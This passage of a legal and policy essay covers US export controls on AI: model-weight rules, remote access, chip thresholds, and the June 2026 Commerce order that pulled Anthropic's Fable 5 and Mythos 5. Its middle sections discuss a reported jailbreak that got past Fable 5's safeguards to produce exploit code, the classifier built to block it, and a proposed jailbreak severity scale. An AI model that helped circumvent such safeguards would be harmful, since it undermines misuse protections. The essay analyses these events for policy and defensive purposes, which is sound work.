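Rozenshtein raises the stronger argument that some answers are themselves controlled technology. ECRA defines technology to include information necessary for the "development, production or use" of an item, while BIS's regulations use the word "required". If a model gives a foreign user unpublished instructions for making a controlled missile part, the developer has sent controlled technology abroad, much as if one of its engineers had emailed the instructions. The license requirement would come from the control on missile technology and would apply whether or not BIS controlled the model. If the instructions were already in a public library, they generally wouldn't be subject to the EAR, and the model could repeat them.

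This argument works for individual answers but is much less convincing as a reason to restrict the whole model, because most answers contain no controlled technology. The Harvard essay points out that the letter to Anthropic named two models but no controlled items that their answers would help someone make. Answers a model hasn't yet given are also only potential technology, and BIS has said that potential access doesn't count as release.

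A company can't have a lawyer classify every answer before a user sees it, so it must rely on automatic filters. Rozenshtein thinks the case for a complete ban therefore depends on whether the filters work. BIS can leave the rest of the service alone if they stop nearly all controlled answers, but if anyone can get past them with a simple jailbreak, blocking foreign access may be the only reliable way to prevent illegal exports. Even if a ban is justified on practical grounds, BIS would still need legal authority to block the harmless answers along with the controlled ones.

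#### Sanctions as an alternative

The Treasury Department has broader power over services under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main sanctions law. Its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services. But the Act protects "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers, and the Treasury has no close equivalent of the "is informed" letter. The Harvard essay expresses doubt that the Commerce Department can rely on the Treasury's interpretation, because Commerce's authority comes from a different statute.

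### The 2025 control on model weights

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created a specific control for model weights in January 2025. The agency reasoned that weights were the part of a model most worth controlling, because the architecture and code are often public, or easier to reverse engineer than the weights are to train again.

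The new entry, ECCN 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's 2023 reporting order. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) put this at roughly double the training compute of the most advanced models at the time, so the entry affected no existing model.

BIS excluded all open weights from control. It also excluded any closed model trained with less compute than a developer would need to match the best open-weight model. This second exclusion could have covered more closed models as open models improved. Applying it would also have required estimating that compute threshold, which is difficult.

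A company that privately improved an open-weight model could lose the exclusion. The entry covered the new version if the extra training was more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or more than 25 percent of the total, whichever was higher. A quarter of any total above 10^26 is already more than 2.5 × 10^25, so the percentage was what mattered. Suppose the original model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations:

- Another 3 × 10^25 operations would be 20 percent of the new total, and the company could export the weights freely.
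- Another 5 × 10^25 operations would be 29 percent, and the weights would fall under the control, unless the exclusion for models no better than the best open one applied.

Exporting controlled weights to any country required a license. A license exception covered recipients with headquarters in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories. Those recipients had to store the weights under strict security and outside China and other arms-embargoed countries. For recipients with headquarters anywhere else, BIS would apply a presumption of denial to license applications. An American company could therefore store its weights in a secure data center in India, but an Indian, Swiss or Polish company normally couldn't have obtained controlled weights.

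BIS also addressed the employment of foreigners. According to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025), companies from the United States or one of the allied countries didn't need a license to disclose technology to their "permanent regular employees", in the United States or abroad. The exemption apparently applied regardless of an employee's nationality. This protected companies' ability to hire foreigners, but left them to manage much of the risk of employee spying through their own vetting.

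The rule also covered some foreign models. If a foreign company trained a large closed model on chips subject to the EAR, BIS treated the weights as subject to the EAR too, including those of fine-tuned or compressed versions.

The license requirement covered model weights and chips, but BIS did not extend it to answering prompts. In explaining the rule, the agency noted that American developers might need to store models abroad to provide "high quality services" to approved foreign customers. Even in its most ambitious control on AI, BIS seems to have assumed that foreigners would keep using hosted American models, which makes it harder to argue that the 2016 definitions already covered such use.

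### Whether the Diffusion Rule is still in force

On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. Many writers treat this as a repeal. The Harvard essay wrongly dates a repeal to that month, and Rozenshtein wrongly writes that Trump rescinded the rule immediately on returning to office.

The Department of Commerce told its staff not to enforce the rule and promised to repeal and replace it later, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). One version of the department's press release used the word "announced" for the repeal and another used "initiated". The department told GAO that it had only begun the repeal process and that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO agreed that the rule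 was still legally in effect in May 2026. It also found that the department's non-enforcement policy was itself a rule that had to be submitted to Congress.

BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, but withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The government's regulatory agenda had described a plan to rescind "portions" of the Diffusion Rule. At midyear, Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) found no formal repeal. On August 17, the Code still contained the provision on foreign-made weights.

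A control on weights was therefore formally in force when the department wrote to Anthropic in June, though the department had promised not to use it. The control might have covered the weights of a large closed model, but wouldn't have covered customers' prompts.

BIS seems to have formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule in November. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, reports that BIS rescinded it in the Federal Register. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a regulation in force since November 19 that restores earlier license requirements for chips. BIS's own announcement (2026) discusses remote access to chips and servers but doesn't mention model weights. ECCN 4E091, the entry for model weights, has probably been removed too. But BIS had once planned only a partial repeal, so the current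 control list is worth checking before sending weights abroad.

The November regulation also restricts remote use without calling it an export. It requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other arms-embargoed countries. BIS can do this because the chips are controlled items that are shipped to a data center and used there. The same method doesn't work well for a model that an American company runs on servers in the United States, because the model isn't shipped anywhere.

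### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress's *Remote Access Security Act* would give BIS explicit power over remote use of controlled items. The House passed the bill on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby. The bill would add "remote access" to ECRA alongside exports, reexports and transfers, including in the sections on licensing and penalties. BIS could then require a license for a foreign person to use a controlled item over the internet, without having to show that anyone released or exported it.

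The bill's definition covers any "item" under ECRA, so it could apply to hosted models as well as chips. The user must be somewhere other than where the item is, and the Secretary of Commerce must determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. An American in Paris couldn't be covered, but a foreign student in Boston who used a model on a server in Virginia could be, because the user doesn't have to be abroad.

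The definition also includes access on a "negligent basis". It isn't clear whether the negligence has to be the user's or the provider's, but a developer that carelessly failed to check its customers might face civil penalties. The bill doesn't lower the standard for criminal liability.

The bill wouldn't require anyone to get a license until BIS imposed a control on remote access, by regulation or perhaps by letter. The Commerce Department would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations, including the security risk and the likely economic effect, but it wouldn't need their approval.

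Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as evidence that BIS lacks this power now. The bill is some evidence, but the regulations and the cloud opinions are better evidence. A vote by one chamber in 2026 doesn't settle what Congress meant in 2018, and legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have.

The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee and was still there in August 2026, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*. Senator David McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, had introduced a Senate version in December 2025, and WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act* lists it in the same committee.

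## Withdrawing a model after release

In June 2026, BIS used export controls for the first time to cut off access to an AI model already on the market. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer so that the partners could use it to defend their networks.

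### Eighteen days in June

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed an "individually-validated license" to give either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. Lutnick didn't explain why the restriction was necessary. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and said the requirement would last "until further notice".

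Anthropic couldn't comply by blocking users outside the United States, because the order also covered foreigners inside the country (except permanent residents), including the company's own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so that night it disabled both models for everyone, as it announced in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). If a service had 200 million users and half of them were foreign, a check that caught 99 percent of the foreigners would still let in a million people, and the company could face penalties for each of them.

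Lutnick's letter explained how to apply for a license, but approving recipients one by one is poorly suited to a consumer product. Six days later, four members of the House were still asking what criteria the department would use.

The government instead restored access through more letters. On June 26, Lutnick dropped the license requirement for Mythos 5 for more than 100 US institutions, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He did not mention Fable 5, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first. This makes sense if officials worried mainly about who was using the model, since they could review a list of institutions but not millions of consumers. For four days, though, Anthropic's foreign engineers could use Mythos 5 but still needed a license for Fable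 5.

On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

| | Restricted by the June 12 order? | June 12–26 | June 26–30 | From July 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American users of Fable 5 | No | No access | No access | Access |
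| Foreign users of Fable 5 | Yes | No access | No access | Access |
| US institutions on Commerce's list | Only their foreign staff | No access | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
| Other Glasswing partners | Only if foreign, or for foreign staff | No access | No access | Fable 5; Mythos 5 still under discussion |
| Anthropic's foreign staff | Yes | No access | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |

American users lost access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks under an order that did not restrict them. After the license requirement ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to determine which other Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5.

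### What Anthropic changed and promised

Anthropic trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests and the model's answers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it blocks the reported jailbreak in more than 99 percent of cases and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. That figure applies to one known technique, so it is little evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one.

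The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained within days of Fable 5's return that it had got worse. This may be because a weaker model was answering more of their requests, although users' impressions are weak evidence.

Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- It will give officials expanded early access to models that advance national security capabilities, along with their safeguards, and assign technical staff to help with the tests.
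- It will quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing.
- It will work toward a shared, voluntary standard for the industry.

Some of these commitments extended Anthropic's nearly two years of work with government testers. But Anthropic made them under, or just after, an order that had shut down its best products. Lutnick had written on June 26 that he could still "reevaluate and adjust the scope of license requirements", according to the Washington Examiner. In a letter described by DW, he linked the end of the controls to Anthropic's promises, including one to look proactively for security problems. The commitments were therefore not voluntary in the usual sense. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the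 result a "fragile truce".

### The dispute over the jailbreak

Much of the government's account comes from David Sacks, who was no longer the White House AI czar. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and used export controls only after it refused.

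The partner was Amazon, whose researchers wrote the report that prompted the order. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House.

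Anthropic said on June 12 that the technique had revealed a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. On June 30 it acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. But it said every model it had tried could write the same demonstration, including its own much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

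If those tests are right, attackers lost almost nothing when Fable 5 was withdrawn, because they could get the same help from models that Commerce did not restrict. Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, but it named the models, and anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, though they may not have seen Amazon's report.

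Officials could reasonably have worried more about what might come next than about what the jailbreak had produced. Fable 5 had the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company had also said that someone would probably eventually find a *universal jailbreak*, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. A gap in the safeguards three days after release might have looked like an early warning. But nearly every powerful model has such gaps, so the same reasoning would justify withdrawing most of them. Anthropic wrote on the first night that such a standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

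The alleged refusal is harder to judge because Anthropic's two posts neither confirm nor deny that officials asked it to fix or withdraw Fable 5 before sending the letter. The company had a fix in under three weeks, so if officials had asked well in advance, it could probably have avoided the order. If they asked only that afternoon, refusing to pull a product immediately on verbal evidence is much easier to defend. Two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick for the dates in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

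In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that when Kessler was asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said this was the job of CAISI, the department's testing center. According to Anthropic, CAISI later tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, since strong safeguards can still have a gap, but it is strange that the best available praise for the original safeguards is attributed to the department that found them inadequate.

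Some critics thought Anthropic had brought this on itself by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus wrote on X that if a company keeps describing its product "as a munition", a government will eventually believe it. Anthropic's warnings may explain why officials were nervous, but they aren't evidence that this jailbreak was serious.

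### How well the cited laws fit

It is doubtful that answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export. Even if it does, Commerce needed a legal basis to require a license. Lutnick cited 15 C.F.R. § 744.22 and 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1).

Under section 744.22, Commerce had to find an unacceptable risk that the models would reach military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give that finding some factual basis, which seems right because any military intelligence service would want a tool like Mythos 5.

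The order's scope is hard to justify because it covered foreigners with no link to Russian military intelligence, such as a nurse in Ottawa who uses Fable 5 to plan a holiday. Blocking Canadians might stop a spy from using a Canadian's account, but the spy could still use an American's, since the order left Americans free to use the model. Harvard Law Review notes that Lutnick didn't explain what the models would make possible for military intelligence.

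Section 4817(b)(1), on interim controls for emerging technologies, fits the subject better, and its purpose isn't limited to military intelligence in a few countries. The four House members asked whether Commerce had completed the interagency and public notice process that they believe the law requires before officials identify a technology for control.

Kessler's testimony suggests that it hadn't. Kessler said the order had gone through no interagency review and hadn't needed one because, unlike license applications, "is informed" letters don't require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. That is how BIS normally handles these letters, but it doesn't answer the House members' question about identifying the technology in the first place.

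Commerce therefore relied on two provisions. One allows a quick letter but is aimed at particular military users, while the other could support a broader control but may require a slower process. A court might have accepted the combination for a narrower order, such as one against named Chinese companies. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce's letters about chip sales usually concern particular customers, and a letter covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

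The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic could also have argued that export rules don't apply to the models, because the rules exempt software that a company has widely disseminated. This defense looks weak for a hosted model like Fable 5, because many people had used it but Anthropic hadn't given any of them a copy.

### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company whose developers include Canadians working from Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On June 23 it sued in federal court in Washington to have the order vacated, and it signaled that it would also seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026).

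In *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, the company argued that the order went beyond what is allowed by ECRA, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (a sanctions law) and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). It also argued that no existing export classification covered access to cloud-hosted models (TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*). The Administrative Procedure Act claim would have been hard to win, because ECRA exempts most export control decisions from that law's rules on judicial review. Legion's claim that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA was probably stronger.

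Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from the firm that represented the company. No judge decided whether the order was lawful, so BIS could issue a similar order again. Kessler told the House committee that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of any company that stays out of the voluntary process in Trump's June order.

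### The Pentagon dispute and suspicions of retaliation

Many people suspected a different motive for the June order because the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court. Anthropic's contracts barred the military from using Claude in lethal autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept the terms. Anthropic refused, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts.

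On February 27, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk. The Pentagon then began removing Anthropic's products from its systems, and defense contractors could no longer use them in government work.

Anthropic sued, alleging retaliation. Its complaint, excerpted in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*, quotes Pentagon officials warning that the company would "pay a price" if it didn't "get on board". According to Gulf Times' *Anthropic has strong case against Pentagon blacklisting*, the complaint also cites Hegseth's description of Claude at the February 24 meeting as "exquisite" technology that the department would "love" to work with. That praise seems inconsistent with treating the company as a security threat. The government says it had come to distrust the company,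 and that hidden guardrails in its models could endanger soldiers and civilians.

Two courts have reached opposite results, under different laws:

- **California:** Judge Lin blocked a designation under the military procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, with a preliminary injunction in March (Lawfare). In August the court found that designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*.
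- **Washington, D.C.:** On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a 2018 law on supply chain security, by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the view that continuing to use Claude posed a national security risk.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the September ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The ruling stands for now, and the request still appeared to be pending on November 20, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026)).

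The evidence that the June order was retaliation is much weaker. Hegseth celebrated it, writing that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. But Commerce, not the Pentagon, issued the order, and did so after a report from one of Anthropic's investors. Two weeks later, White House officials also had OpenAI limit GPT-5.6. Commerce let Anthropic's models return once the company had addressed the jailbreak, even though the Pentagon dispute continued.

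The former Trump adviser Dean Ball, quoted by Kahn, couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Commerce could have cleared up much of this uncertainty by explaining what the threat was and whether other companies' models posed it too, as Just Security recommended at the time.

### Effects on defenders, customers and allies

Defenders probably lost less at first than some accounts suggest. Hendrix writes that many allied governments were already relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the shutdown "stunted" allies' cyber capabilities. But Mythos 5 had been out for only three days, so organizations that relied on Mythos must have been using mainly the earlier Mythos Preview. Anthropic said the order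 didn't affect its other models, so these organizations could presumably keep using Preview, which scored only modestly lower on Epoch AI's index.

The order may have done more harm within Anthropic. Foreign engineers lost access to the models for two weeks, when the company needed people to improve the safeguards. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, expected the order to persuade many Chinese-born researchers to leave American laboratories for China. It is too soon to know whether he was right, but engineers on temporary visas now have reason to wonder whether another order could stop them from doing their jobs.

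Customers learned that they could lose access to a model on a Friday night. Those who could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 lost some quality, but Legion had built its product around Fable 5. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider controls for checking the nationality of their AI users. Such controls would make a future order easier to apply narrowly, but they would also mean collecting passport details from people who use AI only for routine tasks such as spreadsheets.

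The damage to allies' trust may last longest. The former French interior minister Bruno Retailleau wrote that a country that depends on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory". American officials had one specific worry about foreign access. They thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. That worry justified examining one partner but did not justify cutting off Britain and Japan.

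A week before the order, Trump had signed a memorandum directing the national security agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system American forces depend on. Hendrix points out that the government then made Anthropic do nearly the same thing to allied governments. An ally that reads both documents has good reason to want a model it can run itself.

### What an emergency order needs

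Sometimes the government will need to act within hours. If criminals were already using a jailbreak to attack hospitals, there would be no time for a long hearing. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. A sound procedure could let officials act quickly and require them to justify the order soon afterward.

Before the government issues an order, testers should reproduce the jailbreak and try the same task on other available models. CAISI already has access to several companies' models, so it could have made the comparison that Anthropic published on June 30. Anthropic is drafting a jailbreak severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It covers how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic's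 own case looks minor under the first criterion, so the scale would be more credible if government testers helped write it.

Officials should give the developer the technical report and a written deadline, perhaps 48 hours, unless someone is already using the jailbreak to cause harm. The letter of June 12 took effect immediately, and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. A written request would also have left a record of whether the company refused to fix the problem.

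The order should restrict the dangerous ability before it restricts the whole model. Fable 5 could already send suspicious requests to an older model, so Commerce could have asked Anthropic to do this with all cybersecurity requests while the company worked on the classifier. Programmers would have found Fable 5 less useful for a while, but a translator in Madrid could have kept using it. Officials could still order a full shutdown if the company couldn't separate the dangerous requests from the others.

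An emergency order could expire after seven days unless officials renew it with written reasons and say what the developer must do to have it lifted. Under that rule, Commerce would have had to provide both by June 19 or let the order expire. On June 18, the House members were still asking what the developer had to do.

Someone outside the department that issued the order should be able to hear an appeal within days, with access to any classified evidence. Ordinary lawsuits are rarely decided that quickly, and Legion sued on the eleventh day of an order that lasted eighteen days. Customers should be able to appeal too, because a developer that needs officials' goodwill for its next release may prefer to negotiate, as Anthropic did.

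## Chips, open weights and copied models

Even a well-run emergency order takes only one American model off the market, and an adversary may be able to get the same capability another way. It can train its own model on advanced chips bought, smuggled or rented abroad. It can also download open weights, distill a closed model or steal its weights. Export law covers chips in great detail but has much less effect on the other methods.

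### Buying advanced chips

BIS rates AI chips by their *total processing performance* (TPP):

TPP = trillions of dense operations per second × bit length

The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip works with. Chips usually handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so multiplying the speed by the bit length gives both a similar rating. If the ratings differ, the highest one counts. *Dense* means the chip performs every operation. Manufacturers often advertise a *sparse* speed, which is twice as high because they assume half the values in a calculation are zeros that the chip can skip.

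Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gets the same result from the 16-bit speed, 989.5 × 16. Nvidia's data sheet lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations, but that is the sparse speed. Using it in the formula would give 31,664 and wrongly put the H200 over the limit for sales to China.

That limit dates from January 15, 2026. Before then, BIS presumed it would deny licenses to sell such chips to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can move data to and from its memory, which often determines how fast it can run a large model.

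| Chip | Calculation | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Case-by-case review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 1,300 × 16 | 20,800 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 × 8 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The newer B200 fails both tests. The MI325X passes the first by only 1 percent, so officials probably set the limit with that chip in mind. The rule names the MI325X and the H200 as examples.

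Both limits apply to a single chip, and three H200s together have a higher TPP than one B200. A Chinese company can therefore make up for weaker chips by buying more of them, though it will pay more for electricity and networking. The rule's other conditions deal partly with quantity:

- The chip was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.
- Sales to China don't delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them.
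- Total shipments of the chip to China and Macau don't exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory tests a sample from each batch before it leaves the country.
- The buyer screens its own customers, so that banned organizations can't use the chips remotely.

If Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s to American customers, for example, it could send at most 300,000 to China. The cap rises only when Americans buy more of the same chip, so it will barely increase once they switch to newer ones.

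Sellers still need a license for each sale. President Trump announced the policy in December 2025 in exchange for a 25 percent fee for the US government, according to JD Supra. The fee gives the government a financial reason to approve sales it is supposed to judge on security grounds. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to speed up approvals.

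Few of the chips have arrived. On July 14, Kessler told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", as quoted in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By August, the Chinese government was the main obstacle. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that it approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent under its own import licenses. Each company's American license reportedly allowed up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China.

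That condition is hard to reconcile with the January rule, which keeps the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' facilities in other countries. The chips could perhaps go to Hong Kong, which US export law treats as part of China.

### Subsidiaries and smugglers

A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needs a license for advanced chips, as its parent does. BIS has required this since November 2023, but the AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement to a different part of the regulations. When the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce that rule, some exporters wondered whether the older requirement had lapsed too. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance that the requirement still applied, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. Data centers that already had the chips could keep using them until further notice.

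Exporters were therefore unsure about a central part of the chip controls for a year. A seller now has to find out who ultimately owns each customer, wherever the customer is, which is difficult if the owner hides behind several shell companies.

Smugglers don't apply for export licenses. In December 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. If each chip uses about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is roughly 750,000 chips.

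SemiAnalysis keeps much of its data private, but *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) also uses public trade statistics. By value, China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan than Taiwan reports exporting to China. Most of that gap could have innocent explanations. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was first shipped, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in China's figures. The category also includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China.

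The server prices are better evidence. Servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server. Nanos and colleagues put the value of this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. The prices and trade value support the claim that smuggling is happening on a large scale, but they can't confirm the figure of 1.5 gigawatts.

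### Renting chips

Until recently, a Chinese company could avoid the export controls by using chips in someone else's data center. BIS's old opinions on cloud computing let data centers rent out chips to customers in countries where they couldn't have shipped those chips, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The main exception, under the May 2025 policy, was training models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS also warned at the time that it could put foreign companies involved in such training on the Entity List even if they hadn't broken any rules.

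The November 2026 regulation, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is much broader. Exporters need a license if they know that a data center will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The same requirement applies if a data center that already has the chips starts renting them to such companies. Operators already renting chips to them have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

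"Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million, Morrison Foerster explains. For H200s the line falls between 757 and 758 chips:

- 757 × 15,832 = 11,984,824, so the data center doesn't need a license.
- 758 × 15,832 = 12,000,656, so it does.

If 757 H200s ran for 90 days at 40 percent of their peak 8-bit speed, they would perform about 4.7 × 10^24 operations. That is less than 5 percent of Biden's old reporting threshold of 10^26, so nobody could train a frontier model with them in a reasonable time. But a developer could train a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in about five weeks, and distillation could make it quite capable.

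Data centers count as one if they are networked to share work, which prevents an operator from splitting a large cluster on paper. A Chinese company could still rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected operators. Those chips wouldn't help much with one big training run, because they would have to exchange data constantly, but they would work well for running many copies of a finished model.

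The rule exempts *commercial recommender systems*, which choose the videos or products that a website shows its users. The chips that run these systems can also train a language model. An operator may not be able to tell which a customer is doing, so the exemption will be hard to police.

BIS also added a license requirement for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the regulation. It is strange for an agency to say this about its own rule, and the statement suggests that other officials found BIS too lenient or too slow.

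The market seems to have reacted quickly to the rule. According to Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks paused loans for related projects. Even before the rule, Nvidia's cloud partners abroad faced a quota of 51 percent non-Chinese customers, as Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*.

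The rule covers chips that are exported or change hands abroad, but not chips that stay in the United States. This is a large gap because, as Nanos and colleagues point out, Chinese companies can legally build data centers there and use them from China. The Remote Access Security Act could close the gap if Congress passed it.

On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled support for the first time for a group of bills that would tighten restrictions on chip sales to China. Committee members want them in the year-end defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congress passes a defense bill nearly every year, so attaching a smaller measure to it is often the easiest way to get that measure into law. Scott's support removes one obstacle, but in early December the chip measures were still proposals.

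### Open weights and the exclusion for published material

The Export Administration Regulations don't apply to unclassified technology or software that is *published*, meaning that its owner has made it available to the public without restricting further distribution. Posting it on a public website is enough, so once an American developer posts a model's weights for public download, anyone can send them to China without a license. Weights available only to approved researchers who promise not to share them probably wouldn't count as published.

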